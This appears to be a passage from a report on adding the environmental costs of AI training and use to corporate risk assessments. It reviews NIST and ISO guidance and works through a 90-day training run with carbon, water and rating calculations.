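One compromise is for a safety team and an environmental team to keep separate risk registers. The safety team would track weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the environmental team would track energy, water and hardware. This matches Kasirzadeh's network of specialist bodies and partly matches the division of labour that Bengio and colleagues describe. Its weakness is that neither team may be responsible for decisions about a model's size. The environmental team may hear about a new model only when the company needs somewhere to run it. Separate registers work only if both teams report to whoever approves the training run and the release.

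Another option is to include environmental harm in general risk standards but leave it out of capability thresholds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already does something similar in its generative AI profile, which covers environmental impacts. A company following such a standard would have to consider the harm, but its water use would not affect its models' scores on biology tests. Chin similarly concludes that developers must manage risks at the start of the supply chain, while others must manage the many risks outside developers' control further along. However, a general standard could let a company note the problem without acting on it.

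A size threshold would limit assessment to the cases that matter. Şimşek suggests setting consumption thresholds based on the public interest and reserving some computing capacity for uses certified as beneficial. The Green Screen Coalition wants governments to cap data centres' energy demand or halt their construction. A less drastic version would require a full assessment only for large training runs, services or sites, so a university training a small model would not need one.

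How well an environmental threshold works depends on its unit. A limit on training computation would be easy to apply, since the EU already uses one to identify the most capable models, but it would miss everyday use, which accounts for most AI computing. A fixed number of tonnes makes sense for carbon, but a water threshold should depend on the local supply. A site that takes two million litres a day would use 0.2% of the supply in a region that consumes a billion litres a day, and 10% in a town that consumes 20 million.

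## How can a risk assessment include environmental costs?

A company can include environmental costs in a risk assessment with a few figures and a decision about what to do if they are too high. Published guidance covers the figures fairly well but mostly leaves the decision to the company.

### What the published guidance covers

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, lists environmental impacts among 12 risks, alongside weapons, hacking and biased outputs. NIST covered only risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative dangers from future systems, whereas developers' frontier frameworks focus mostly on those dangers.

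The Profile suggests that a company document the environmental impacts it expects when it makes design decisions, measure or estimate the impacts of training and running its models, and check whether any carbon offsets work. NIST sets no limits on these impacts, and said in 2024 that there was no agreed method for estimating them. The Profile may suggest only these three actions because its working group concentrated on four other subjects, such as testing before release.

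The Profile supplements a general framework from 2023, which has an online Playbook of suggested actions. The Playbook covers mining, electronic waste and rebound effects as well as energy and water. It also suggests that organisations set acceptable levels of resource use and emissions, and decide what to do if a system exceeds them. This is much closer to the thresholds in a frontier safety framework than anything in the Profile. But the Playbook is voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

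The American guidance may soon change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to climate change from the general framework, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is revising the framework and will then update the Playbook. Its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still lists the Profile. As NIST describes it, the instruction mentions climate change but not energy, water or waste, so NIST could comply and still keep most of its environmental guidance.

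Outside the United States, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and which auditors can certify that a company follows. It requires companies to document how their AI systems affect society, according to Thamer James' *ISO 42001 societal impacts of AI systems* (2025), a consultant's guide. Aviso Consultancy's *Assessing societal impacts of AI systems* quotes the standard as listing natural resources and greenhouse gas emissions only as examples of what these effects "can include". That may be why Eticas found no match for its environmental category in the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful for ensuring that companies return to the subject, since it includes monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*.

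ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (TR 20226) covers hardware from mining to disposal and lists metrics for impacts ranging from cooling water use to light pollution. It also lists ways to reduce the damage, such as running computing jobs when the grid's electricity is cleaner. Companies can't be certified against it because it is a technical report and sets no requirements. The first edition, published in July 2025, is still current.

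ISO/IEC 42005, also from 2025, is a guide to assessing how an AI system affects people and society. It aligns with environmental and other assessments, according to BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). A company could therefore reuse its work under ISO 14001, the general standard for environmental management. ANSI's catalogue entry *Information technology* (2025) lists a new 2026 edition of that standard.

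### A 90-day training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a model in a rented data centre, using equipment that draws an average of 100 megawatts for 90 days. NIST sets no limits, so the ones in this example are illustrative.

The developer first sets a boundary for what the entry in its risk register counts. Here the entry includes the final training run, the site's cooling and other overheads, and the power plants that supply the electricity. Server manufacturing gets a separate line. Everyday use needs its own entry because it can soon consume more electricity than training did. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and 2.5 billion prompts a day, the finished model would take about 14 months to use as much electricity as its training. Experiments and failed runs also need an entry, or the developer could make the footprint look smaller by calling part of the work research.

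Next, the entry needs an owner. NIST suggests documenting whether the person who handles concerns about an AI system has the authority to modify, limit or stop its use. A sustainability manager may not have that authority. The head of model training does, but also wants the training run to go ahead, so someone else should check the figures.

The developer can then estimate the impacts with the formulas given earlier, assuming a PUE of 1.2, a WUE of 0.5 and a grid that emits 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

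| Impact | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity | 100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days | 216 GWh |
| Site electricity | 216 GWh × 1.2 | 259 GWh |
| Carbon dioxide from electricity | 259 GWh × 0.35 kg per kWh | 91,000 tonnes |
| Water consumed on site | 216 GWh × 0.5 litres per kWh | 108 million litres |
| Water consumed at power plants | 259 GWh × 3.1 litres per kWh | 800 million litres |
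| Share of emissions from making the servers | 46,000 servers × 5.5 tonnes × 90 days ÷ 6 years | 10,000 tonnes |

The figure in the last line assumes servers like the Google one described earlier, and it would double if they lasted three years instead of six. The two water figures are separate because the power plants probably draw on other rivers.

The developer needs thresholds to turn these figures into ratings. Suppose it rates emissions from electricity as low below 20,000 tonnes and high above 100,000, and water use as low below 1% of the local daily supply and high above 5%. The run consumes an average of 1.2 million litres a day on site. That is 0.2% of the supply in a city that provides 600 million litres a day, but 8% in a dry town that provides 15 million.

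The developer can now compare the plan with alternatives. In the table, the low-carbon grid emits 0.04 kg per kilowatt-hour and the coal-heavy one 0.64 kg.

| Option | CO₂ (tonnes) | Share of local water | Carbon rating | Water rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, in the large city | 91,000 | 0.2% | Medium | Low |
| Large city, low-carbon grid | 10,000 | 0.2% | Low | Low |
| Large city, coal-heavy grid | 166,000 | 0.2% | High | Low |
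| Dry town, original grid | 91,000 | 8% | Medium | High |
| Dry town, low-carbon grid | 10,000 | 8% | Low | High |
| Dry town, original grid, dry coolers | 98,000 | Almost none | Medium | Low |
| Dry town, original grid, model needing half the power | 45,000 | 4% | Medium | Medium |

The developer shouldn't average the two ratings. For the dry town with a low-carbon grid, a low and a high would average to a medium, which would hide the threat to the town's water. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid this problem in their privacy audits by grading a system on its worst result. In their example, a model revealed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of attempts as the tests got harder, and the 84% determined its grade. An environmental entry could likewise use the higher of the two ratings as its overall rating.

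Dry coolers solve the town's problem by saving 108 million litres of water there, but if they raise the PUE to 1.3, they also add about 7,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 67 million litres of water use at power plants. The change is probably worthwhile if the power plants are on a large river, but much less so if they draw on the same scarce supply as the town.

Moving from the original grid to the low-carbon one would avoid about 80,000 tonnes of emissions. At $190 a tonne, that would prevent about $15 million of climate damage. The move would therefore be worthwhile for society as a whole if it cost less than $15 million, even if it made no financial sense for the developer.

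A smaller model needs a more careful comparison. NIST suggests checking whether using extra resources in training saves more when people use the model. If an additional 50 GWh of training saved 0.1 watt-hours on each of 2.5 billion daily prompts, the savings would equal the extra training energy after 200 days. An entry that covers only the training run would record this improvement as an increase in energy use.

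The developer also has to set a trigger, which links a rating to an action. In this example, if either carbon or water is rated high, the run cannot start until the executive who approves training has considered the alternatives. The executive must then choose one or explain in writing why the original plan should go ahead.

The trigger should also apply during training. If equipment failures stretch the run from 90 days to 100 at the same power, emissions reach about 101,000 tonnes and the carbon rating rises to high. In the dry town, a hot day that triples water use would take 24% of the supply, so the developer could agree with the water utility to pause training on such days. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a pause would lose little work, but it would leave expensive chips idle.

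The developer then reports the results to the people who can use them. Executives need the totals and the alternatives, while the water utility needs the peak daily use. The developer should label each figure as measured or estimated.

Finally, the developer reviews the entry after the run and replaces its estimates with meter readings. If the measured PUE is 1.35 instead of the estimated 1.2, the run emitted about 102,000 tonnes and should have had a high carbon rating. The next assessment can start from the measured figure. The developer should review the entry earlier if the site, the size of the model or the local water supply changes.

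### How such entries fail

An offset can make an entry look harmless without helping people near the data centre. Suppose the developer chooses the dry town, buys offsets for all 91,000 tonnes and records its emissions as zero. The site still consumes 108 million litres of the town's water. If it burns gas for power, its neighbours still breathe the exhaust. Jhaveri and Palat (2025) say that companies often buy renewable energy credits that obscure their true emissions, in *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*.

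NIST's advice to check offsets addresses only part of this problem, since even an offset that removes carbon from the air doesn't restore groundwater. The developer should therefore base the carbon rating on location-based emissions and list offsets and clean-power contracts separately.

Efficiency figures can mislead in a similar way. If a company halves the energy per prompt while the number of prompts triples, total energy use rises by half, but an entry that tracks only energy per prompt would show a 50% improvement. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company improved its efficiency and bought more renewable power. That figure covers the whole company, so AI isn't responsible for all of the increase. An entry should track efficiency but base its trigger on totals.

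A developer that rents computing power may not have the data centre's figures. Trellis' *Sustainable AI tools frameworks best practices* (2026) points to sample questions and contract language that the Business Council on Climate Change has published for companies buying AI software. A developer could make similar demands of a data centre before signing a contract, when the developer has the most bargaining power.

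If the data centre still refuses, the developer has to work with a range. On-site water use in the company reports mentioned earlier runs from 0.15 to 1.61 litres per kilowatt-hour, so this training run could consume between 32 million and 348 million litres. In the dry town, that would be 2% to 26% of the daily supply. Using the highest plausible figure until the data centre provides a better one would give efficient operators a reason to share their data, while leaving the field blank would reward operators for withholding it.

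The most serious failure is an entry that could never change a decision. A developer could set its carbon limit at a million tonnes, 11 times what this run would emit. Or it could set a sensible limit but fill in the entry after it has signed the data centre contract and announced a release date. Before anyone calculates anything, the owner can check for this by naming a result that would make the company change its plan. If there isn't one, the entry is only a record, though it can still help with the next run.

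As a stronger remedy, Schön and colleagues propose that governments require life cycle and systemic risk assessments before developers can release a model, deploy it on a large scale or make major additions to infrastructure. The assessments would weigh a model's social benefits against its environmental costs, and independent checks would replace self-reporting. Making approval depend on the assessments could prevent a company from ignoring the results. But by the time a model is ready for release, its developer has already used the 259 GWh to train it, so an assessment of training has to come before the developer chooses a site and a model size.
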